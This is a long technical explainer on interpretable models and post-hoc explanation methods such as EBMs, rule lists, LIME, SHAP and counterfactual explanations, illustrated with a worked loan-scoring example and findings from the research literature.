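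A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own. A rule like "minus 6 points per missed payment" meets this standard, but a weight on an anonymous index bought from a data broker doesn't, because the reader can't tell what the index measures. Even a clear weight can mislead, since it depends on what else is in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

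Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee. The guarantee helps a lender that retrains its model every month know that any change in the model came from the data, but it doesn't help a loan applicant.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, since a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models can also become hard to interpret, because they often need heavily engineered features to match a deep network's performance, and those features no longer have obvious meanings.

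### Trees, rule lists and point scores

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes how the usual algorithm grows a decision tree. The algorithm tries thresholds on every feature, such as more than two missed payments, keeps the split that gives the most accurate classification, and repeats the search within each group. It stops when the added complexity outweighs the gain on held-out data.

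This approach is fast but short-sighted, because the algorithm never revisits an early split. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that such a method might use 200 conditions where five would have been equally accurate. The alternative is to search for the best complete model, which means minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

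The size might be the number of leaves in a tree, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, adding a leaf is justified only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible model would take far too long even for small datasets, so researchers have proved theorems that rule out most models in advance.

One resulting algorithm, CORELS, produces rule lists. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

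Point scores are older than machine learning. Rudin traces them to a 1928 scheme for predicting which prisoners would violate parole, and physicians have since written hundreds. The RiskSLIM algorithm derives them from data by searching for whole-number points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each feature it uses. One of its scores has five lines about age and prior arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. The total gives the risk of arrest within three years of release:

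risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

A score of 1 means a 50% risk, and a score of 4 means a 95% risk. A person could add up the points on paper, but choosing the points well is hard. According to Rudin, one of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before he used the algorithm.

### Additive models and the loan score

Point scores belong to a larger family. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out, they are a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models, which in turn belong to the generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM has the form

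g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a starting value, and each function f turns one feature into a contribution. If the link function g leaves its input unchanged, the starting value and contributions add up to the prediction. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, g is usually the logistic link, and they add up to the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the lender's additive score starts from the reference applicant's 60. It adds one point for each thousand of income above 36,000, subtracts one for each thousand of debt above 6,000, and subtracts six for each missed payment. The applicant earns 42,000, owes 18,000 and has missed three payments, so the score is

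60 + 6 − 12 − 18 = 36.

This is 16 points below the required 52, so the lender refuses the loan. The officer can also work out other cases by hand. If one of the missed payments turns out to be the bank's mistake, the score rises to 42, which is still too low. If the applicant then repays 10,000 of the debt, it reaches 52.

The opaque model gave the same applicant 30, possibly because its trees penalise missed payments more when debts are high. A purely additive model can't represent this, because each contribution depends on a single feature. The lender could add a term for the pair, f(debt, missed payments). If that term were −6 for this applicant, the two models would give the same score.

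Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are GAMs that learn such curves and pairs automatically. Training builds a long series of small trees, each of which uses only one feature and corrects a little of the error left by earlier trees. The trees for each feature together make up its curve, which can bend or jump to fit the data. For example, debt might have no effect on the score up to 10,000 and then lower it steeply. The algorithm then adds a limited number of pairs, which the lender can display as heat maps. An EBM is decomposable in Lipton's terms, because a credit specialist can check whether each curve makes sense, but it is not simulatable, because hardly anyone could calculate its output in their head.

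Inspecting the curves can reveal errors that accuracy figures don't show. Sankaran recounts a well-known case in which a model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was fairly accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. Because the model was editable, its developers could remove the asthma effect.

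Editing has limits, however. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes an EBM trained to identify survey respondents who had had a heart attack. At a single threshold, the share of heart attacks it found was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Weakening these terms and shifting the starting value for each sex reduced the gap to 1 point. Setting a separate threshold for each sex did the same, and that method also works with opaque models. The EBM's advantage was that the researchers could see which terms they were changing.

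### Prototypes and concepts

A photograph is made of pixels rather than features like income or debt, and a curve for each pixel would be meaningless. Researchers have therefore tried to build neural networks that base their predictions on features people recognise.

Prototype models compare a new case with parts of earlier ones. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, the network finds prototypes for each species, which are typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It also learns to measure how similar two image parts are. In a new photograph, it looks for parts that resemble its prototypes, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total. The user sees the new image next to the prototypes, and these comparisons are the ones the network used. Rudin reports that such networks have been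 about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

Concept bottleneck models put named concepts between the input and the output. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) had a network first predict clinical signs, such as bone spurs, from a knee X-ray, and then grade the arthritis from those signs alone. If a doctor sees that the network has missed a bone spur, the doctor can correct that concept, and the grade changes. A lender could similarly use an opaque network to estimate concepts such as "steady income" and "regular overdrafts" from bank statements, and a scorecard to add up the points. Someone must first label thousands of statements so that the network can learn the concepts.

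### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations are the wrong approach to decisions that deeply affect people's lives. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, someone affected by a decision can't tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

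This reasoning works best against surrogate models, because a counterfactual explanation doesn't try to imitate the opaque model. If the lender reruns the model with 5,000 less debt and the score passes 52, that change would have been enough. Rudin replies that counterfactuals still don't help people combine a score with information the model never received. A judge who knows that a crime was unusually brutal has to adjust the risk score, but can't tell by how much or whether the score already accounts for the brutality. If the score were transparent, the judge could check whether it included that factor.

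Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). CORELS's three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, so this comparison doesn't prove that simple models can match complex machine learning.

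The argument also depends on interpretable models not being much less accurate than complex ones. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. When the data consist of meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, since real projects involve repeated rounds of cleaning and redesign. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, which improved the predictions by more than 1%.

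In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and explain it afterwards. According to Rudin, interpretable models did as well as opaque ones on the data. A team that included her submitted an additive model instead and won a prize.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. A finite dataset isn't enough to identify one best model, and usually many models with quite different forms come close to the best accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler model can approximate well, so the simpler model may be in the set too.

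As Rudin acknowledges, this theory describes what to expect and doesn't guarantee that a given dataset has a large Rashomon set. An interpretable member may also be hard to find. Models that are equally accurate overall can still give different results for individuals. A lender would refuse the applicant with three missed payments using either the additive score or the trees, but another applicant might get 54 from one and 50 from the other. That applicant's outcome depends on which model the lender chooses, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

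### How large the gap is

Benchmark results conflict, partly because the benchmarks include different opaque models. A heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues supports Rudin. They trained ten models on 442,067 responses to a US health survey and measured the probability that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above one who hasn't. With all 39 features, every model scored about 0.89. Two of these features, a prior diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were probably consequences of the heart attack. Without them, all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the EBM at 0.8430 and plain logistic regression at 0.8405. Removing the two unsuitable features therefore lowered the score about ten times as much as switching from the best model to the worst. A lender could make the same mistake by including a field that staff fill in only after a customer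 has defaulted.

Opaque models tend to do better than interpretable ones on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's ranking of 99 methods. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means the odds are ten to one that a method does better than another on a given dataset. For each method, the last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, on average.

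| Method | Type | Rating, all datasets | Rating, classification only | Error the best method would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 4% |
| LightGBM | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,410 | 1,416 | 17% |
| EBM | Interpretable, additive | 1,254 | 1,302 | 21% |
| Linear model | Interpretable if small | 988 | 1,070 | 34% |

The EBM's rating implies that it would beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets. Their errors differ only modestly, so a lender could reasonably pick the EBM. All the figures except Kumo-Tabular's are for tuned models that combine several versions, which makes the models harder to inspect. A single tuned EBM has a rating of 1,220.

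The larger gap is between the EBM and tabular foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular. Developers train these neural networks in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. The lender then supplies its past loans as context, and the network predicts new cases without further training. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested two foundation models and found no advantage, but both were from an earlier generation. They score 1,303 and 1,246 on TabArena, about the same as the EBM, which is consistent with that finding. Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth fitted the methods of 2018 better than the best methods of late 2026.

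A lender can still learn little about its own loans from an average over 51 datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared only interpretable methods, on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, EBMs did best, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models did poorly. For predicting one of two classes, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. None of the dataset properties measured in the study reliably predicted which classifier would do best. A lender that wants to predict default therefore has to compare the methods on its own data.

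Interpretable methods are also improving. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data that its developers describe as interpretable. It matched XGBoost, another method based on boosted trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. If such methods catch up, a lender could use a foundation model to produce its scorecard and then inspect it as usual.

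### Images, secrecy and cost

Rudin's position is hardest to defend for raw inputs such as images, sound or text. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, share her distrust of post-hoc methods. But they expect developers to keep preferring large neural networks, because the networks' abilities and ease of use outweigh their opacity. They propose making the networks themselves more interpretable. In one of their designs, a first stage selects a small group of features for each case and passes only these to a specialised subnetwork. The user knows for certain which features the prediction used but not how the subnetwork used them, whereas a scorecard shows both. Language models pose the same problem on a far larger scale.

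Companies have commercial reasons to keep models opaque, since nobody would pay per prediction for a model with three rules that fit on a card. Rudin sees policy as the only solution, and proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would be hard to enforce, because a company could always say that it had looked for such a model and found none. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least make them try those methods.

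Lenders also worry that applicants will game a published score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward only changes that make someone a better borrower, so "gaming" it would be harmless. Lipton's account of credit scoring suggests that such a score is hard to design. People can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either, since FICO itself has suggested ways for people to raise their scores.

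Interpretable models can take more work to build. Someone who knows lending has to define sensible features and constraints, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes setting. Interpretable models can also be faster to run once built. In the heart attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the stronger of the two foundation models needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

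### When people misread a clear model

An interpretable model gives people something to inspect, but they may not understand what they see. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue that transparency leads to understanding only when people can reason about what they are shown, which depends on their background knowledge. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues, for instance, missed most of the planted errors even when they had a GAM.

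In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of transparency in a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. They saw either how the model calculated the price or only the result. The model's predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect how participants responded.

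People who saw the clear model with two features were better at predicting its output, as expected of a simulatable model. But they didn't follow its advice more closely when it would have helped. When the model was badly wrong about an apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the error than those who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them and distracted them from the odd apartment.

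The participants were not property experts, and a loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day may do better. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that people overseeing a model are less likely to follow a wrong score if they can see the sum. A lender would have to test this with its own officers on cases where the score is wrong.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for two public-policy settings in *It's Just Not That Simple*, which predates the strongest tabular foundation models. They tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature. People understood the opaque models about as well as the interpretable ones, and more information sometimes confused them. The researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but no clear advantage for interpretable models either.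 These findings concern what people understood, so they don't count against the other reason for using interpretable models, that an auditor can check exactly what the model does.

Prototype and concept models may mislead even an auditor, because part of the model is still a deep network. The bird classifier adds up similarities to its prototypes, but the network determines what counts as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that its similarity scores can differ from human judgements. Changes that people barely notice, such as those from image compression, could substantially alter the scores. Showing two bird heads side by side therefore doesn't establish that their shape or colour produced the match, though a user will assume it did.

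A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a probability for each concept, such as 0.83 for "steady income", and the exact number can encode other facts about the input. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used only these two outputs to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Neither concept applied to these digits, so the predictions should have been no better than guessing, but they were clearly better.

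Leakage weakens one of the main attractions of these models, the ability to exclude a sensitive attribute's influence. Sankaran suggests treating the attribute as a concept and setting its weight to zero, so that it can't affect the prediction even through related features. If the remaining concepts leak, however, it may still do so. A lender can check for leakage by replacing the concept probabilities with yes-or-no answers and measuring accuracy again. A sharp fall would suggest that the scorecard relied on more than its named concepts, although some of the loss could come from discarding real uncertainty about those concepts.

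## Explaining an opaque model after training

If the lender decides that the several hundred trees predict enough better than a scorecard to justify using them, it needs a method for explaining the score of 30. Most such methods change the applicant's figures, run the model again and record how the score changes. Because they make different changes and summarise the results differently, two methods can give different explanations for the same applicant even when both work as designed.

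### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple surrogate model to the opaque model's behaviour near that case. It needs only to submit inputs and read outputs, so a lender can use it on a model it rents from a vendor and can't inspect.

The first step is to choose features that a person can read, which may differ from the ones the model uses. For text, each feature can be the presence or absence of a word. For images, it can be the presence or absence of a patch of similar pixels, which LIME removes by greying it out. For tables, the standard software divides each numerical feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. The applicant's debt of 18,000 might become the feature "debts between 15,000 and 25,000", which is either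 true or false of any other applicant.

Next, LIME generates artificial cases and has the model score them. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default procedure for tables. LIME creates 5,000 artificial applicants by picking a random range for each feature and then a random value within that range. It draws each feature separately, so it ignores links between them, such as the tendency of people with high incomes to carry larger debts. With three features and four ranges each, about one artificial applicant in 64, or about 78 of the 5,000, falls in the same range as the real applicant on every feature.

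The third step gives more weight to artificial applicants who resemble the real one. If k is the number of features on which the two fall in different ranges, the weight is

weight = e^(−k / 2ν²).

The kernel width, ν, sets how far "near" extends. Garreau and von Luxburg give its default as the square root of three-quarters of the number of features, or 1.5 for the loan's three features. An artificial applicant who differs on one feature gets a weight of 0.80, and one who differs on all three still gets 0.51. With a width of 0.5, those weights would be 0.14 and 0.002.

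Finally, LIME fits the surrogate, usually a linear model with few features. It looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an artificial applicant, z′ is the same applicant described in the readable features, f(z) is the opaque model's score and π(z) is the weight. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features. They first selected the most useful features and then fitted their coefficients, which are the attribution.

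An example from the LIME paper shows how explanations can help a developer find a flaw in a model. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The flaw didn't lower the measured accuracy because the held-out messages had the same headers.

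### How LIME's settings change the answer

Every step involves a choice. Because debts are grouped into ranges, an applicant who owes 18,000 and one who owes 24,000 get the same explanation if their other figures match, apart from sampling noise. But a small extra debt that moves someone into the next range can produce a completely different explanation. The sampling is also random, and *Green LIME* (2025) warns that separate runs can give conflicting explanations. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable only by reusing the same draw. Taking more samples makes explanations vary less between runs.

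LIME's kernel width is its hardest setting to justify. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a wine classifier at several widths and got drastically different attributions, with every coefficient zero at the smallest width. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that wider kernels make explanations more stable but less faithful to the model. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrow kernels recovered the structure more clearly. There is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width on real data, where the structure is unknown.

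Very wide kernels also change what the coefficients mean. Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas imply that, with four ranges, the coefficient for debts approaches

4/3 × (average score in the applicant's debt range − average score overall),

where both averages are over the artificial applicants. This says how the model treats people with similar debts in general, and very little about someone who also has three missed payments.

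The lender must also decide which of the model's outputs the explanation should imitate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that LIME fits a linear model to probabilities, although a linear model can produce values below 0 or above 1. Fitting it to log-odds avoids this, but the coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which are harder to relate to the decision.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the explained model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that features the model ignores get coefficients of zero, apart from noise. For models that divide applicants into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead. This lender has reason to be careful, because its model is made of trees.

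Running LIME takes little expertise or time. Ribeiro and colleagues used a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds. Setting it up well requires someone who understands regression and sampling, and a credit specialist who can choose sensible ranges. These people should at least rerun LIME with several seeds and widths, and report how closely the surrogate fits the artificial applicants.

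### Dividing the gap with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to a specific total, whereas LIME's coefficients need not. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of how much profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues. In an explanation of a model, the features replace the employees and the model's output replaces the profit.

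For n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's score when the features in S are "present" and the others are "absent". A model can't run without a feature, so whoever computes the explanation has to define what absence means. In Baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, absent features take the values of a reference case. For the loan, this is the reference applicant, who earns 36,000, owes 6,000 and has missed no payments.

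Three features can be present or absent in eight combinations, so the lender runs the model eight times.

| Figures taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Income | 66 |
| Debt | 50 |
| Missed payments | 44 |
| Income and debt | 54 |
| Income and missed payments | 50 |
| Debt and missed payments | 26 |
| All three | 30 |

The formula is equivalent to switching the features one at a time from the reference applicant's values to the applicant's, in every possible order, and averaging each feature's effect on the score. In the first order below, income raises the score from 60 to 66, debt lowers it to 54, and missed payments lower it to 30.

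| Order | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | +6 | −12 | −24 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | +6 | −20 | −16 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | +4 | −10 | −24 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | +4 | −10 | −24 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | +6 | −20 | −16 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | +4 | −18 | −16 |
| Average | +5 | −15 | −20 |

The averages sum to −30, which is the whole gap between 60 and 30. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For debt, it is

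1/3 × (−10) + 1/6 × (−12) + 1/6 × (−18) + 1/3 × (−20) = −15.

Debt lowers the score by 10 points when it is the first feature to change and by 20 when missed payments and income have already changed. The model subtracts more points for debt when someone has missed payments, and the average splits this joint effect between the two features. With the additive scorecard, every order would give the same three numbers.

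Shapley values divide up an existing gap, and they don't predict what happens when one figure changes. In the table of scores, the applicant's income and debt with no missed payments score 54, enough for approval. A loan officer who used the attributions as advice would expect a clean payment record to restore only 20 points, giving 50, which is still a refusal. The officer would then wrongly conclude that no single change could have saved the application.

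### How SHAP handles real models

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP. They proved that only one way of dividing a model's output among the input features has three properties: the contributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination with other features. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three.

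The practical difficulty is the number of combinations, which doubles with every feature. Three features need eight runs, but thirty need over a billion. One solution is to sample some of the orders and average those. Another, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's, with the weights

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. In the loan case, the six mixed combinations each get a weight of one-third. The regression must match the scores of 60 and 30 exactly, and it returns +5, −15 and −20. With more features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, so its answers vary between runs.

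Both approaches need only the model's inputs and outputs. Chen and colleagues compared their speed on three datasets. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each sampled group of features with the group of all the others came closest to the true values for a given amount of computing. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features whose effects vary most did better.

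The lender has access to its own trees, so it can use TreeSHAP and avoid sampling altogether. The "interventional" version works through the leaves of each tree and calculates exact Shapley values, in time proportional to the size of the model and the number of reference cases. The "path-dependent" version estimates a different kind of Shapley value from the number of training cases that went down each branch. Anyone who sets up the software has to know which version it is running, because their charts look alike.

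### Choosing the reference

The reference applicant is the most important setting in the loan example. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns 36,000, has missed no payments and owes the same 18,000 as the applicant. This person scores 50. The same eight scores now give +4 for income, −24 for missed payments and 0 for debt, because a feature that equals its reference value can't contribute to the difference in scores. Debt's contribution has changed from −15 to 0, although the model and the applicant are the same.

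No reference is neutral. Zero is a common default, but an applicant with zero income is a strange standard of comparison. Chen and colleagues show that even the coding of a feature can matter. In their example, two models make identical predictions, but the effect of being male is zero if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1.

Many users therefore average over a set of references. Averaging the results for the two reference applicants above gives +4.5 for income, −7.5 for debt and −22 for missed payments. These add up to −25, the difference between 30 and the references' mean score of 55. Using several hundred past applicants as references prevents any one unusual applicant from dominating the average, but the lender still has to decide whether to include all applicants or only those it approved. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) calls a single reference perhaps the most intuitive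 option, but notes that it is hard to know where to place one.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues for choosing the reference by its output when a decision has a pass mark. The reference applicant scored 60, which is 8 points above the pass mark of 52, so the attributions explain a 30-point gap even though the applicant was only 22 points short. If the reference scored exactly 52, the attributions would divide up those 22 points. But many different applicants score 52, so the lender would still have to choose one or average over them.

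Using a reference also creates unrealistic combinations, such as one person's income with another person's debts. The alternative is to fill in absent features from people who resemble the applicant on the present ones. If debt is present, the missed payments would come from past applicants who owed about 18,000. Chen and colleagues call Shapley values computed this way conditional, and those that ignore the links between features marginal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which leads to marginal values.

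Conditional Shapley values are harder to estimate, since few past applicants match on many features at once. They also spread credit among related features, including ones the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, and conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero contributions. Chen and colleagues describe a model of mortality that didn't use body mass index, yet the index seemed important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

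Chen and colleagues defend both kinds for different purposes. An auditor checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features may find the conditional kind useful. A lender that must state the real reasons for a refusal should use the marginal kind, because the conditional kind could attribute the refusal to a feature the model did not use.

The uniqueness proof shows that once the lender has defined v(S), only one division has the desired properties. But the lender can't use the proof to defend its definition of v(S), which is what most of the disagreement is about. Sundararajan and Najmi think the variety of versions makes the proof meaningless, which is a little too strong.

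Feature contributions also depend on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explanations of a probability, its log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision could disagree about which feature mattered most and even whether its effect was positive. The loan example shows a milder shift. If v(S) is 1 for scores of at least 52 and 0 otherwise, the contributions are +1/6 for income, −1/3 for debt and −5/6 for missed payments. Missed payments then count two and a half times as much as debt, compared with one and a third times when the score itself is explained.

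These choices can affect people's confidence without improving their decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) gave 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values, using the same screen throughout. Over 3,735 case reviews, no version made decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. Participants found explanations with a zero reference especially confusing, and several other versions made them more confident. A lender therefore shouldn't pick the reference its officers like best, since they may like it because it makes them feel confident.

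### Searching for a counterfactual

Attributions explain why the applicant scored 30 when someone else scored 60, while a counterfactual explanation states what would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval, holding constant the variables the explanation doesn't mention.

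To find it, they leave the model alone and adjust the input x′ to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the new score is from the target y′, which is 52 for the loan. The second is the distance between the new input and the applicant's real one. The search starts with a small λ, which favours small changes, and increases it until the score is close enough to the target. Since the first term also penalises scores above the target, a lender would do better to accept any score of 52 or more.

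The eight scores in the Shapley table allow a crude search. With no missed payments, the applicant would score 54 and get the loan. If the applicant instead had the reference applicant's debt of 6,000, the score would be only 50. A proper search would also try values that the table doesn't cover, such as one missed payment and debts of 10,000, or no debts.

The result depends heavily on how the search measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, one student needed to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible on a four-point scale. The search chose this change because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even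 an impossible increase counted as a short distance.

They recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, and adding up the results. Counterfactuals found this way tend to change only a few features. With this formula, the same student's counterfactual left the grade average alone and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9. The formula would fail for a lender if more than half of its applicants had missed no payments, because the median absolute deviation of missed payments would be zero. Somebody would then have to set a sensible scale by hand.

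The search can also return impossible values. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first results included fractions and negative numbers, so the researchers had to fix race at one value or the other. After that, the counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which revealed that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

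They used an optimiser that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input change the output fastest. A tree's output changes in sudden steps and has no useful gradient, so the lender needs a search method that only submits inputs and compares the scores. With either method, a developer and a credit specialist have to list which inputs may change and within what limits.

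A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change with different inputs, which may not match what would happen if the applicant acted on it. The search changes one number on the application and keeps the others fixed, but a person who pays off debts may have to work longer hours or miss other payments. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoid causal assumptions because accurate causal models are hard to build. The score of 54 also doesn't mean that a clean record would have made this applicant more likely to repay. Shapley values have the same limit. The marginal kind, as Chen and colleagues put it, intervenes on the values that enter the computer and not on the things those values represent. Choosing a counterfactual that would be useful to an applicant is a separate decision about the explanation's content.

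### Gradients and saliency maps

For neural networks that classify images, developers often use a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The developer needs access to the network's internals or to software that calculates gradients from them.

A gradient describes only very small changes. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, illustrate the problem with a creature that has six legs and four wings, which someone takes for a bee. If it had three wings, they would probably still call it a bee, since it may have lost one, but if it had two, they might call it a fly. If they considered only the change from four wings to three, they would conclude that wings don't matter. Similarly, the gradient for debt could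 be zero in a network whose penalty levels off at 15,000, even if the applicant's debts have lowered the score by many points.

Integrated gradients address this by moving in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the real input x and adding up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Like Shapley values, the contributions then add up to the full difference between the two outputs, and they depend on the reference. If the reference is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even when the model recognises a crow by its colour. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the method doesn't work for tree ensembles, so the lender couldn't use it for its loan model. A saliency map shows only where the influential pixels are. A bright patch on a bird's head doesn't show whether the network responded to its shape, its colour or something else.

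### Similar cases and global surrogates

Example-based explanations use past cases instead of numbers. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe methods that use the trained model to find the training cases most similar to the new one. For the loan model, two applicants might count as similar if most of the trees sort them into the same leaf. The officer could then see five past applicants whom the model treats much like this one, and whether they repaid.

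Finding similar training cases requires the training records as well as the model's internals. It also takes some judgement to choose a measure of similarity and to protect other customers' data. For privacy, a lender might show the cases to its officers but not to applicants. The cases can help an officer notice that the model has grouped an applicant with people who have little in common with the applicant. They don't show which feature made the cases similar or how much it affected the score.

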